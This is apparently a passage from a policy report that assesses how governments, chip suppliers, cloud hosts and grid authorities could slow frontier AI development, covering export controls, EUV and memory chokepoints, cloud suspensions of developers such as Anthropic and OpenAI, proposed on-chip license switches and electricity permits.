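A developer could rent fewer chips from each of many unlinked data centers. This would help it serve customers or run small experiments, but it couldn't easily combine the chips for one frontier training run. Hiding its identity is a more promising way around the rule. BIS expects data centers and chip sellers to investigate a customer's direct and indirect owners, but a chain of shell companies could fool a business that doesn't check carefully.

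The rule could also take away computing power that Chinese developers already rent, which most chip controls cannot do. Data centers already serving them have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions." This gives operators a strong reason to drop their Chinese customers if they want more Nvidia chips, but less reason if they are content with the chips they have. BIS will review applications case by case, so the effect also depends on how many it approves.

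### How far the controls have held China back

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* concludes that US export controls keep China's total AI computing power substantially below that of the US industry. Leading Chinese developers have repeatedly said that a shortage of computing power makes it hard for them to compete at the frontier. Rhodium Group treats chip smuggling, renting computing power abroad and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) as only partial solutions to the shortage.

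Critics and defenders of the controls disagree about what this shortage has achieved. Critics point out that Chinese developers still make models close to the frontier. Rhodium Group itself expected China to match, within months, Anthropic's Mythos, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed Washington. Defenders reply that Chinese developers would have done even better with more chips.

A short calculation suggests both can be right. Suppose Chinese and American developers have equally good methods, and effective compute grows ninefold a year for both, as in the earlier example. A developer with a fifth of its rival's chips would be ln 5 / ln 9 = 0.73 years behind, or just under nine months. So Chinese models could trail by less than a year even if the controls had cut their developers' computing power by four-fifths.

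The same calculation also supports the critics, since it implies that halving a developer's computing power would set it back less than four months. Distillation could shorten the delay further, because a developer can copy some of a stronger model's abilities with much less computing than it took to create them. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it is more useful for keeping up with the leading developers than for overtaking them.

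The long-run effect of the controls is also disputed. They have cut China off from Nvidia's best chips, which gives Chinese companies and their government more reason to build a domestic supply. Rhodium Group thinks China's ability to compete on computing power will ultimately depend on whether that effort succeeds. If it does, American controls will become much less effective, but probably not within six months. Chinese chipmakers also face controls on the machines they need.

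### Chip controls on the four tests

BIS has clear legal power over chip sales to foreign developers. It has no direct power over sales inside the United States, where the five largest developers do most of their work, so export controls fail the first test for those companies.

A letter from the Commerce Department can bind Nvidia the same day, so the speed of a restriction depends on how quickly officials decide to act. The Megaspeed case suggests that Commerce may wait for months even when other departments press it to act. A president who wanted a restriction could overcome that delay, as the Treasury and National Security Council apparently did with the remote-access rule.

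Chinese developers can partly get around the controls, at extra cost and usually on a smaller scale. If a developer had been tripling its computing power every year, six months without new chips would leave it 42 percent short of that trend and, on the assumptions above, put its models about three months behind schedule. Smuggling chips or renting computers would shorten the delay, while losing access to computers it already rented would lengthen it.

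Only some of the controls have lasted. The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022, under both Biden and Trump, but the H20 restriction lasted three months and the AI Diffusion Rule was never enforced. BIS can relax controls as quickly as it can impose them, and Nvidia has billions of dollars a quarter to gain from persuading it to relax them.

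## Lithography machines, chip factories and memory

Export controls on finished chips mostly change who buys them. Restricting the machines, factories and memory needed to make those chips could reduce the total supply, which would affect American developers as well as Chinese ones.

### Why so few companies matter

An EUV machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and mirrors direct the resulting light onto a silicon wafer. ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades making this reliable enough for factories, while its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV. ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at around 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027, for a total of about 85, and was considering another 30 percent for 2028, for about 110. ASML warned in October that its supply would fall short of AI-driven demand in both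 years, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, reported that customers were eager to secure machines for 2030.

Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines, but neither has matched TSMC at making large numbers of working chips with the newest processes. Chip designers can't switch factories quickly, because each manufacturer's process needs its own version of the design, and adapting one takes a year or more. TSMC is expanding its advanced packaging. Analysts expected the capacity of its main packaging process, CoWoS, to grow from about 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to well over 100,000 a month by the end of 2026.

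The memory beside the processor is high-bandwidth memory, a stack of eight or more memory chips. In late 2025, SK Hynix had 57 percent of this market, Samsung 22 percent and Micron 21 percent. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their 2026 output before the year began, so they had little to spare for a customer that lost its supplier. When memory is the scarcest part, a halt at SK Hynix alone could cut production of AI chips by more than half.

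### Governments that could order a stop

The parts of an AI chip cross several borders, and a government can require a license at each one. ASML ships machines to Taiwan and South Korea, the Korean companies ship memory to Taiwan for packaging, and most of the finished chips leave Taiwan to go into servers.

| Government | What it could block | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines leaving the European Union | EU Dual-Use Regulation and a 2023 Dutch regulation on chipmaking equipment |
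| Taiwan | TSMC's chips leaving Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act |
| South Korea | Memory from SK Hynix and Samsung leaving South Korea | Foreign Trade Act |
| United States | American parts and software, and many foreign goods made with American technology | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |

The Dutch government has used its power over chip equipment exports several times. It published a regulation on June 30, 2023, that took effect two months later. Bird & Bird's *Dutch national additional export control measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* explains that exporters have to apply to the Central Import and Export Office for a license. When the trade minister extended the regulation to more machines in 2024, she gave one day's notice, as the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*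 (2024) shows. The license requirement isn't limited to China, so a minister could in principle refuse a license for a machine bound for TSMC. The minister would need a security reason, and ASML could challenge the refusal in court.

The United States can also act on ASML directly. In October 2023 it restricted two older ASML models on its own, arguing that they contained American parts, according to teiss' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. The Dutch extension in 2024 brought those models back under Dutch licensing, a change that ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) describes as in line with American export rules. But ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so BIS could require a license to export each one.

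This gives BIS a more direct way to limit American developers than its controls on finished chips. BIS could also require licenses for American parts and tools going to TSMC, or for Korean memory made with American technology and shipped to Taiwan.

Taiwan showed in September 2025 that it was willing to restrict chip exports for political reasons. It announced that exporters would need permission to send many kinds of chips to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office, but suspended the plan within days. South Korea's trade ministry has similar powers over strategic goods, though it would probably have to add high-bandwidth memory to its list of those goods first.

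ASML, TSMC or a memory maker could also refuse to supply its customers without a government order, but that would break contracts, and ASML might face a European competition case for abusing its monopoly. A government order removes most of that risk, since supply contracts usually excuse a seller when the law forbids delivery.

### How long each kind of stop takes

Refusing to deliver new lithography machines would take the longest to have an effect. ASML had delivered roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025, so chipmakers will start 2027 with about 365. If ASML then delivered none for six months, they would have about 10 percent fewer than planned. Data centers would not run short of chips for 8 to 15 months. Engineers need three to six months to assemble and test a new machine, and a wafer then spends three to four months in the factory. Packaging and testing take another month or two,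 and building and installing servers takes one to three. TSMC could delay the shortage further by moving EUV capacity from phone chips to AI chips.

Withdrawing service and spare parts affects machines that are already in use. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says these machines need constant maintenance, which ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron provide through full-time staff at their customers' factories. Some experts think all of China's most advanced chipmaking tools would be inoperable within a year without that help.

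If TSMC's EUV machines failed at an even rate over a year, a quarter would be down after three months and half after six. But finished wafers take about four months to become working chips in a data center, so developers would have no shortfall until the fifth month. If their computing power would otherwise have tripled in a year, they would be only 1 to 2 percent short after six months.

The one-year estimate may understate what a factory can do alone. ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China locally, so Chinese factories could rehire them. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. A Chinese company might supply the laser for an older lithography machine, and unauthorized parts sellers are common, but China has no good substitute for the whole machine. TSMC also has excellent engineers, but it has no alternative supplier for the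 specialized parts of an EUV machine.

Stopping shipments from TSMC would work much faster, though developers would still receive chips that had already left the factory. Nvidia held $19.8 billion of inventory in October 2025, equal to almost four months of its production costs. But that included raw materials and unfinished chips, some of which would be stuck at TSMC. Deliveries to data centers might therefore continue for one to four months, leaving developers without new chips for the last two to five months of a six-month stop.

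| Act | Time until data centers get fewer chips | Shortfall in computing power after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new EUV machines | 8 to 15 months | None |
| Withdrawing service and parts | About 4 months | 1 to 2% |
| Stopping TSMC's shipments | 1 to 4 months | 17 to 37% |

These figures apply to total computing power, including the large stock of chips already installed, and assume that it would otherwise triple each year. A halt in memory shipments would take slightly longer to have an effect than a halt at TSMC, because TSMC could keep packaging processors until its stock of memory ran out. The effects would last longer if memory makers stopped production as well as shipments. It takes around half a year to turn a blank wafer into a finished stack of memory, so a restarted factory would have nothing to sell for months.

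### Refusals that lasted

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government blocked ASML's first such sale at the last minute, under heavy American pressure. Chinese chipmakers turned to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older kind that can print finer patterns if a factory exposes the same wafer several times. They bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, and now run over 300. Repeated exposure costs more and yields fewer good chips, but Huawei uses it to make its Ascend AI chips.

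The refusal to export EUV lithography machines to China has lasted seven years, through changes of government in both The Hague and Washington, and it has made Chinese AI chips scarcer and worse. It cost ASML little because other customers wanted the machines. But this lever works slowly, because a Chinese factory could keep using its existing equipment, and the lack of EUV only became a serious constraint when it tried to make more advanced chips.

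The United States stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020. On May 15, BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to Huawei-designed chips made in foreign factories with American tools. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders but could ship chips already in production until September 14, which gave Huawei four months to stockpile chips. In the last quarter of 2020, Huawei shipped about 40 percent fewer phones than a year earlier. Its phone sales fell much further in 2021 as the stockpile ran down.

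Huawei had provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, yet TSMC's total revenue rose in 2020 because other customers took the capacity. The ban also did not fully cut Huawei off from TSMC. In 2024, investigators found that TSMC had made parts of Huawei's AI chips for another Chinese company, apparently without knowing where they would end up. BIS then wrote to TSMC, which stopped shipping certain advanced chips to Chinese customers within days.

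### Measures that retaliation undid

In late May 2025, BIS sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main sellers of chip design software, requiring licenses for sales to China. It withdrew the letters on July 2 as part of a deal in which China agreed to speed up its exports of rare earths. Even a permanent ban would have done little to slow AI development within six months, because designing an advanced chip takes about two years and factories can keep making chips whose designs are already finished.

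Rare earths are a group of 17 metals whose uses include strong magnets. ASML's machines contain such magnets, as do cars and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, China began requiring licenses to export seven of these metals, in response to American tariffs. The following month, Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets.

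China announced much wider controls in October 2025. These added five more rare earths and, for the first time, covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. Officials would also decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended these controls for a year. The United States in turn suspended a new rule that had extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed companies.

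On November 9, 2026, China extended its pause on the October rare earth controls to January 10, 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The April 2025 licensing remains in force. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports a similar pause, until January 27, for China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban on exports to American military users still applies.

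China therefore has its own lever, which it can use by letting a suspension expire. The effect on AI chips is uncertain. Car factories ran short of magnets within weeks, but chip factories use only small amounts of most rare earths and keep stocks of materials. Makers of chipmaking machines are probably more exposed, and a shortage there would take many months to reach data centers.

The dispute over Nexperia shows how retaliation can hit a supply chain at a different point from the original measure. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips, many of them for cars. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law, the Goods Availability Act, which let him block company decisions that could endanger supply. Wingtech remained the owner, although people often call this a seizure. An Amsterdam court separately suspended Nexperia's chief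 executive, who was also Wingtech's founder, and transferred control of Wingtech's Nexperia shares to others.

On October 4, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting finished chips. Those operations packaged about 70 percent of the company's products. By the end of October, Honda had halted a factory in Mexico for lack of chips. China began to allow exports again after the Trump-Xi meeting, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it.

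The court's measures remain in place. In November 2026 it ordered further steps to protect Nexperia from interference by Wingtech, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Disobeying could bring penalties of up to €300 million, but Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reports that a Chinese court had already frozen 2.14 billion yuan of assets. The officials the Dutch court appointed are now looking for investors in Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

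The court's measures may have outlasted the minister's order because a minister can withdraw an order in exchange for chips or metals, and a judge cannot. Neither the order nor the court's measures have given the Dutch side control of the factory in China.

### Turning away the best customers

All of these measures were aimed at China or Chinese owners. A supplier that wanted to slow frontier AI would have to refuse the customers that pay it most. TSMC earned more than half of its 2025 revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips. When it dropped Huawei, other buyers made up for the lost orders, but no other buyers could make up for losing the whole AI industry's orders.

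ASML has opposed restrictions that would cause it much smaller losses. It expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales this year (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Its finance chief argued in October that losing more of that market would speed up China's development of competing machines.

He was objecting to the MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in April 2026. The bill would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they didn't, the United States would impose the restrictions itself through the foreign direct product rule. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch introduce MATCH Act* lists five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC, whose factories would lose all foreign equipment and support. A House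 committee has approved the bill, but Congress has not passed it.

The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), and the trade minister told parliament that it went "far, far too far" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Since the government is fighting this hard to protect a fifth of ASML's sales, it is unlikely to give up the rest unless it comes to see frontier AI as an emergency.

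Allies have sometimes restricted each other's chipmakers. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan began requiring individual licenses for three chemicals that Samsung and SK Hynix needed, one of them used in EUV lithography. The Korean companies drew on their stocks and looked for other suppliers, Japan soon approved some of the licenses, and the restrictions barely affected chip production. South Korea retaliated with its own trade restrictions, and Japan lifted the licensing requirement in 2023.

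The United States has also backed away from hurting suppliers it depends on. In August 2025, BIS announced that Samsung and SK Hynix would need licenses to bring American equipment into their factories in China, starting at the end of the year. Before the requirement took effect, BIS gave them approval to bring in equipment for all of 2026.

Retaliation over a general slowdown would probably come from Washington as well as Beijing. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling machines to TSMC, the United States could withhold the light sources that ASML needs to build more. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, so its government would take a great risk by cutting off American AI companies. But American pressure on allies can fail. In 1982, according to ChinaTalk, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a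 Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

Because EUV machines are in short supply, ASML could take the gentler option of not expanding production, which wouldn't require abandoning any customer. If it made 65 machines again in 2027 instead of 85, chipmakers would end the year with about 4 percent fewer EUV machines than planned. This would pace AI development, but far too slowly to matter within six months.

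### The four tests applied to chip production

The four governments have real power over these companies, more than BIS has over chip sales inside the United States. The main legal doubt is whether their export laws can be used for this purpose, since the governments have used them against foreign threats and never to slow an entire industry among allies.

These governments can act within days of deciding to, but nothing suggests that any of them would. Their past actions targeted Chinese companies or, in Japan's case, a neighbor in a diplomatic dispute. The United States, or several governments at once, would have to push for action against the biggest customers of ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix.

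Developers would find it very hard to work around a production halt at TSMC, because no other factory has the spare capacity and moving a design takes at least a year. They could still make better use of the chips they have, and Chinese developers could keep buying Huawei's chips. A halt at TSMC alone would therefore slow American companies more than Chinese ones, unless ASML and its Japanese counterparts also stopped servicing their machines in China's factories.

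How long these measures have lasted depends on who bears the losses. The EUV refusal and the Huawei ban cost the suppliers little and have lasted for years. The design-software letters and the Dutch minister's order at Nexperia each ended within two months, after China cut off something that Western manufacturers needed. A halt to TSMC's shipments would harm far more companies and would have to withstand their lobbying for one to four months before data centers began to run short of chips.

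## Cloud companies, data-center operators and switches built into chips

A company that runs a data center can suspend a developer's access to chips already in use within hours, whereas even a halt at TSMC would take one to four months to leave data centers short of chips. The company disables the developer's accounts or disconnects the developer's machines from the network. This stops everything running on them, including training runs, experiments and service to the developer's own customers.

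A host can suspend service while leaving the contract in force, or it can terminate the contract, often after weeks or months of notice. It can also refuse to supply more capacity, but that only slows the developer's growth.

### Who hosts whom

Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centers, mostly on chips it designed itself. SpaceXAI also owns its main training sites. Willison (2026) quoted a May 2026 SpaceX filing that identifies Colossus II, one of the company's data centers, as the training site for its Grok 5 model. Meta relies mainly on its own data centers but also rents some capacity.

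OpenAI and Anthropic depend on other companies for computing power. Oracle announced in November 2026 that OpenAI had trained its Astra-6 model at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) lists $730 billion of computing contracts signed by OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and about $138 billion with Amazon. These three companies hold 94 percent of the total. OpenAI is still adding hosts. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported one new site in August, and *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported a six-year contract with TensorWave, a smaller cloud company, in November.

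| Developer | Where it trains | Outside companies that could suspend it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly rented data centers | Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and smaller hosts |
| Anthropic | Mostly rented data centers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centers | Hosts of its rented capacity |
| Google DeepMind | Google's data centers | None |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's data centers | None |

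A suspension by one host would probably hurt a developer's experiments and customers more than its largest training run. Training software regularly saves the partly trained model, so the developer could resume the run elsewhere if it had stored a copy there and could free up a large enough cluster. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software Anthropic built to spread its work across hosts and types of chip.

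Suppose a developer's computing power had been tripling every year and one host supplied a third of it. Losing that host would set the developer back by ln 1.5 / ln 3 = 0.37 years of growth, or four to five months. If all its hosts suspended service at the same time, its development would stop.

### What the contracts allow

Cloud companies' standard contracts give them broad rights to suspend customers. Amazon's contract lets it suspend a customer immediately if the customer threatens security, exposes Amazon to legal liability or falls behind on its bills. Amazon can also end the agreement immediately to comply with the law or a government request. An official who has no power to order Amazon to cut off a customer could therefore still give it contractual grounds to do so by requesting it.

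The largest developers negotiate their own terms. They have probably insisted on narrower limits on when a provider can suspend service, because their whole business depends on this computing capacity, but outsiders can't easily check. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed with regulators.

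A host that suspended Anthropic without good grounds would risk losing a lot of money. Anthropic is due to pay Google at least $121.3 billion over the life of its contract, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It can leave any of these agreements if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*), and an unjustified suspension would probably qualify. Amazon could then lose an average of $11 billion a year through 2036. Sean calculates that Anthropic's commitment makes up 19 percent of the cloud business Amazon has under contract.

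Amazon would also owe damages. Its standard contract caps them at the fees the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months, though some courts won't apply such a cap to deliberate wrongdoing. If the cap applied, the lost business would deter Amazon more than the damages. A government order would remove most of the legal risk, as it would for a chip supplier.

SpaceX could leave its two agreements with Anthropic at much lower cost. Either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that the first agreement could end by early April and the second by the end of May, so a decision in early December to leave both would just meet the six-month cutoff. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences",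 and that it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

Anthropic would struggle to replace that capacity in time. SpaceX will charge about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once it has delivered all the capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's longer-term commitments to other suppliers at about $46 billion for the year to September 2027. SpaceX could therefore account for around 45 percent of the combined cost, but a smaller share of the computing power, because short-term capacity is more expensive.

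Anthropic's customers would bear most of the immediate loss. When the companies first made the deal, The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that the capacity would go primarily to inference. Without it, Anthropic would have to choose between serving fewer customers and taking chips away from research. But SpaceX would use the chips for something else, perhaps Grok or another developer's models. Giving notice would slow Anthropic and help a competitor, but might not slow frontier development as a whole.

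### Hosts that are also investors and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own part of Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, where the cloud companies collect a fee. Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter. After OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft owned about 27 percent of that company. A cloud company that suspended a developer it partly owns would reduce the value of its own shares in that developer.

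Cloud companies that compete with their AI customers, however, have a reason to limit the computing power they supply. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reports. A host could do that without suspending any customer's service, by delivering new capacity late or offering less when a contract is renewed. The effect would grow as slowly as that of a halt in chip deliveries. The host would also have a strong reason to use the chips for its own models.

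So far, income from AI developers has mattered more to hosts than rivalry with them. Musk's company rents Anthropic computing power that it could have used for Grok, and Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more in loans or investment if Anthropic meets certain conditions. This suggests that hosts won't cut off the largest developers on their own initiative. They might still cut them off under government pressure, since they have government contracts and many other customers to protect. Amazon's chief executive reportedly had a role in the events surrounding the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, which suggests that hosts and officials discuss particular developers.

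The hosts have far more influence over Anthropic as suppliers than as investors. Their investments give them little formal power over what it trains. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that carries no vote on ordinary company matters.

### Parler, Nayara and an Israeli military unit

On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend its service the following night. Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline on schedule and sued. On January 21 a federal judge found that Parler was unlikely to win its claims and declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler came back with another host in mid-February, after about five weeks offline.

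In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft cut off the company's email and other office services. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the cutoff. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft took seven weeks to investigate, then disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the first report.

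In all three cases the host could act quickly once it had decided to. Microsoft spent seven weeks finding out what the customer was doing, and a host that objected to a particular training run could face a similar delay. The cases also show that a small customer can recover easily, because other companies could provide ordinary servers, storage and email. The Israeli unit used Microsoft's delay to leave.

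Parler reportedly paid Amazon about $300,000 a month, a negligible sum for Amazon, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $900 million a month, 3,000 times as much. A large frontier developer is therefore much less likely than Parler to lose its host, but it would find a replacement much harder to get, because few companies have tens of thousands of connected AI chips to spare. If it had kept to its contract, it would also have a better case in court than Parler did.

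### What a government could require of cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that companies providing large amounts of computing power act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. These companies could check who their customers are, keep records of large training runs and refuse service to a developer that broke the rules. The United States has proposed requiring the customer checks and the records, but mostly for foreign customers.

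In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule, similar to the "know your customer" rules for banks. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help hackers. Commerce could also have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreign customers or for customers in particular countries. The proposal rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021 and a 2023 order by Biden. Commerce had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Trump then revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training, but left his own in place.

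A second proposal did cover American developers. In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring companies to file quarterly reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and on computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The proposal, which BIS had not finalized, also depended on the order that Trump revoked.

Officials would have learned from both sets of reports which data centers to ask about and could have acted sooner, but the reports wouldn't have slowed anyone directly. Regulators would still need information from the developer, because a host can learn only so much from its own records. A customer that rents 100,000 H100s for 30 days could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations at peak speed. At the 15 to 35 percent efficiency assumed earlier, it would perform between 4 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵, below the reporting threshold. The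 host also couldn't tell from the bill whether the customer had done one big run or hundreds of experiments.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreign users who reach controlled chips over the internet. BIS's November 2026 rule covers those users only through its conditions on chip sales. The bill would let BIS require a license for the access itself, even if the data center's operator didn't want to buy more chips.

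The bill covers only foreign users, so it wouldn't let BIS order Oracle to suspend OpenAI. Such an order would require emergency powers or a new law. The law would have to cover everyone who operates a large AI data center. If it covered only companies that sell computing to others, Google and SpaceXAI could keep training in their own data centers.

### Switches inside the chips

A limit built into the chip could bind even a developer that owned its data center or whose host refused to cooperate. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for preventing training runs above a chosen size. It would combine controls in the chips, a registry of chips and customers, and rules on who could make and buy chips. They argue that the system would probably collapse if any one of these parts were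 missing.

The most powerful proposed control is a license that expires. The chip would work only for a set time, or a set number of operations, until its owner loaded a new license with a valid digital signature. A regulator could stop the chip by withholding the next license, without finding the chip or connecting to it. If licenses lasted a month and expired on different days, half the chips would stop within about two weeks and the rest by the end of the month.

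A simple limit on computation is harder to design. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible first ceiling for a training run. At typical efficiency, 10,000 H100s would reach it in about one to two and a half months, with each chip performing only 10²¹ operations. A chip that spent the same time answering customers' questions might perform as many, so counting each chip's operations wouldn't reveal a forbidden run. Designers could add a "fixed set" limit, which lets each chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of others. This would make large training runs very slow while leaving most inference unaffected. The ceiling would also have to fall as training methods improved.

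Location checks are the simplest of these controls. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which returns a signed answer. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers from the server. This helps to catch smugglers, but it doesn't restrict chips that are where they are supposed to be.

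By December 2025, Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Expiring licenses and training limits are still proposals for frontier chips, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware controls aren't ready to deploy. Nvidia opposes any remote off switch. In August 2025, after China had questioned it about possible backdoors in the H20 chip, Nvidia argued that hackers could exploit such a switch.

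Nvidia has already tried limiting what its chips could compute. In February 2021 it released a graphics card that ran at half speed when it detected Ethereum mining, so that more cards would go to gamers. Within a month Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 outside programmers had defeated it on most cards that had it. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would try harder than the miners did, so a switch would need protection in hardware as well as software.

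That protection would take years to install. If designing a chip takes two years, and manufacturing and installation take another six months, chips with switches would come into use about two and a half years after the decision. If the world's computing power kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6 times a year, it would by then be 11 times what it is now, none of it with switches. If every new chip from then on had a switch, chips with switches would provide 62 percent of total computing power a year later.

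Nvidia could move faster by adding a license check to the firmware, the basic software that runs its existing chips. But data-center owners could decline the update, and Google and Amazon would also have to change the chips they design. If owners were willing to install such a check, it would be easier for a government to ask them to suspend the developer's access instead.

### How suspension and chip switches do on the four tests

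Cloud companies and data-center operators can physically stop OpenAI and Anthropic, and contracts or a government request may give the hosts the right to do so. They have no such power over Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI. Nobody can yet switch off a frontier developer's chips through the hardware.

A host could act within hours, but it would give up billions of dollars a year and help its competitors, so it would probably wait for a government to insist. SpaceX could leave its agreements with Anthropic at little cost, but that would take until spring.

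A developer could partly replace one host by moving its most important work to others, but it couldn't replace all of them. But if the hosts agreed among themselves to refuse it, they could face an antitrust case for a group boycott, so they would be safer acting under a government order. Developers that own their data centers could still carry on unless the order covered them too.

Suspension is also easy to reverse. A judge could order a host to restore service during a lawsuit, and the developer could resume training within hours.

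## Electricity regulators, grid operators and local permits

Even Google and SpaceXAI, which no outside host can suspend, need electricity for their data centers and permits to build them and to burn gas for power. The authorities that control electricity and permits can refuse a data center a grid connection, curtail its power once it is connected, or withdraw a permit.

Refusing to connect a data center to the grid affects AI development years later. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) puts typical build times at 12 to 18 months, so most data centers due to open in the next six months probably already have their permits and connections. A refusal would work faster if it covered finished buildings still waiting for power. In late 2025, two new data centers in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the city's utility couldn't yet supply them.

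Curtailment is an instruction to a large electricity user to cut its consumption for a time. It can interrupt training within minutes.

Withdrawing a permit usually stops construction. It could stop training only if the permit covered generators the data center needs to run, and the owner could normally challenge the decision before it took effect.

### Who controls power in the United States

| Holder | What it can do | Legal basis |
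|---|---|---|
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Accept, reject or change grid operators' rules on connection and curtailment | Federal Power Act, sections 205 and 206 |
| State utility commissions | Set the terms on which utilities serve large customers | State utility laws |
| Regional grid operators | Study new connections and order cuts during shortages | Rules approved by FERC or, in most of Texas, by the state |
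| Energy Department | Order power plants to run and deliver electricity in an emergency | Federal Power Act, section 202(c) |
| State and local air agencies | Grant, refuse or revoke permits for turbines and generators | Clean Air Act and state laws |
| States, counties and cities | Stop approving new data centers | State statutes and zoning powers |

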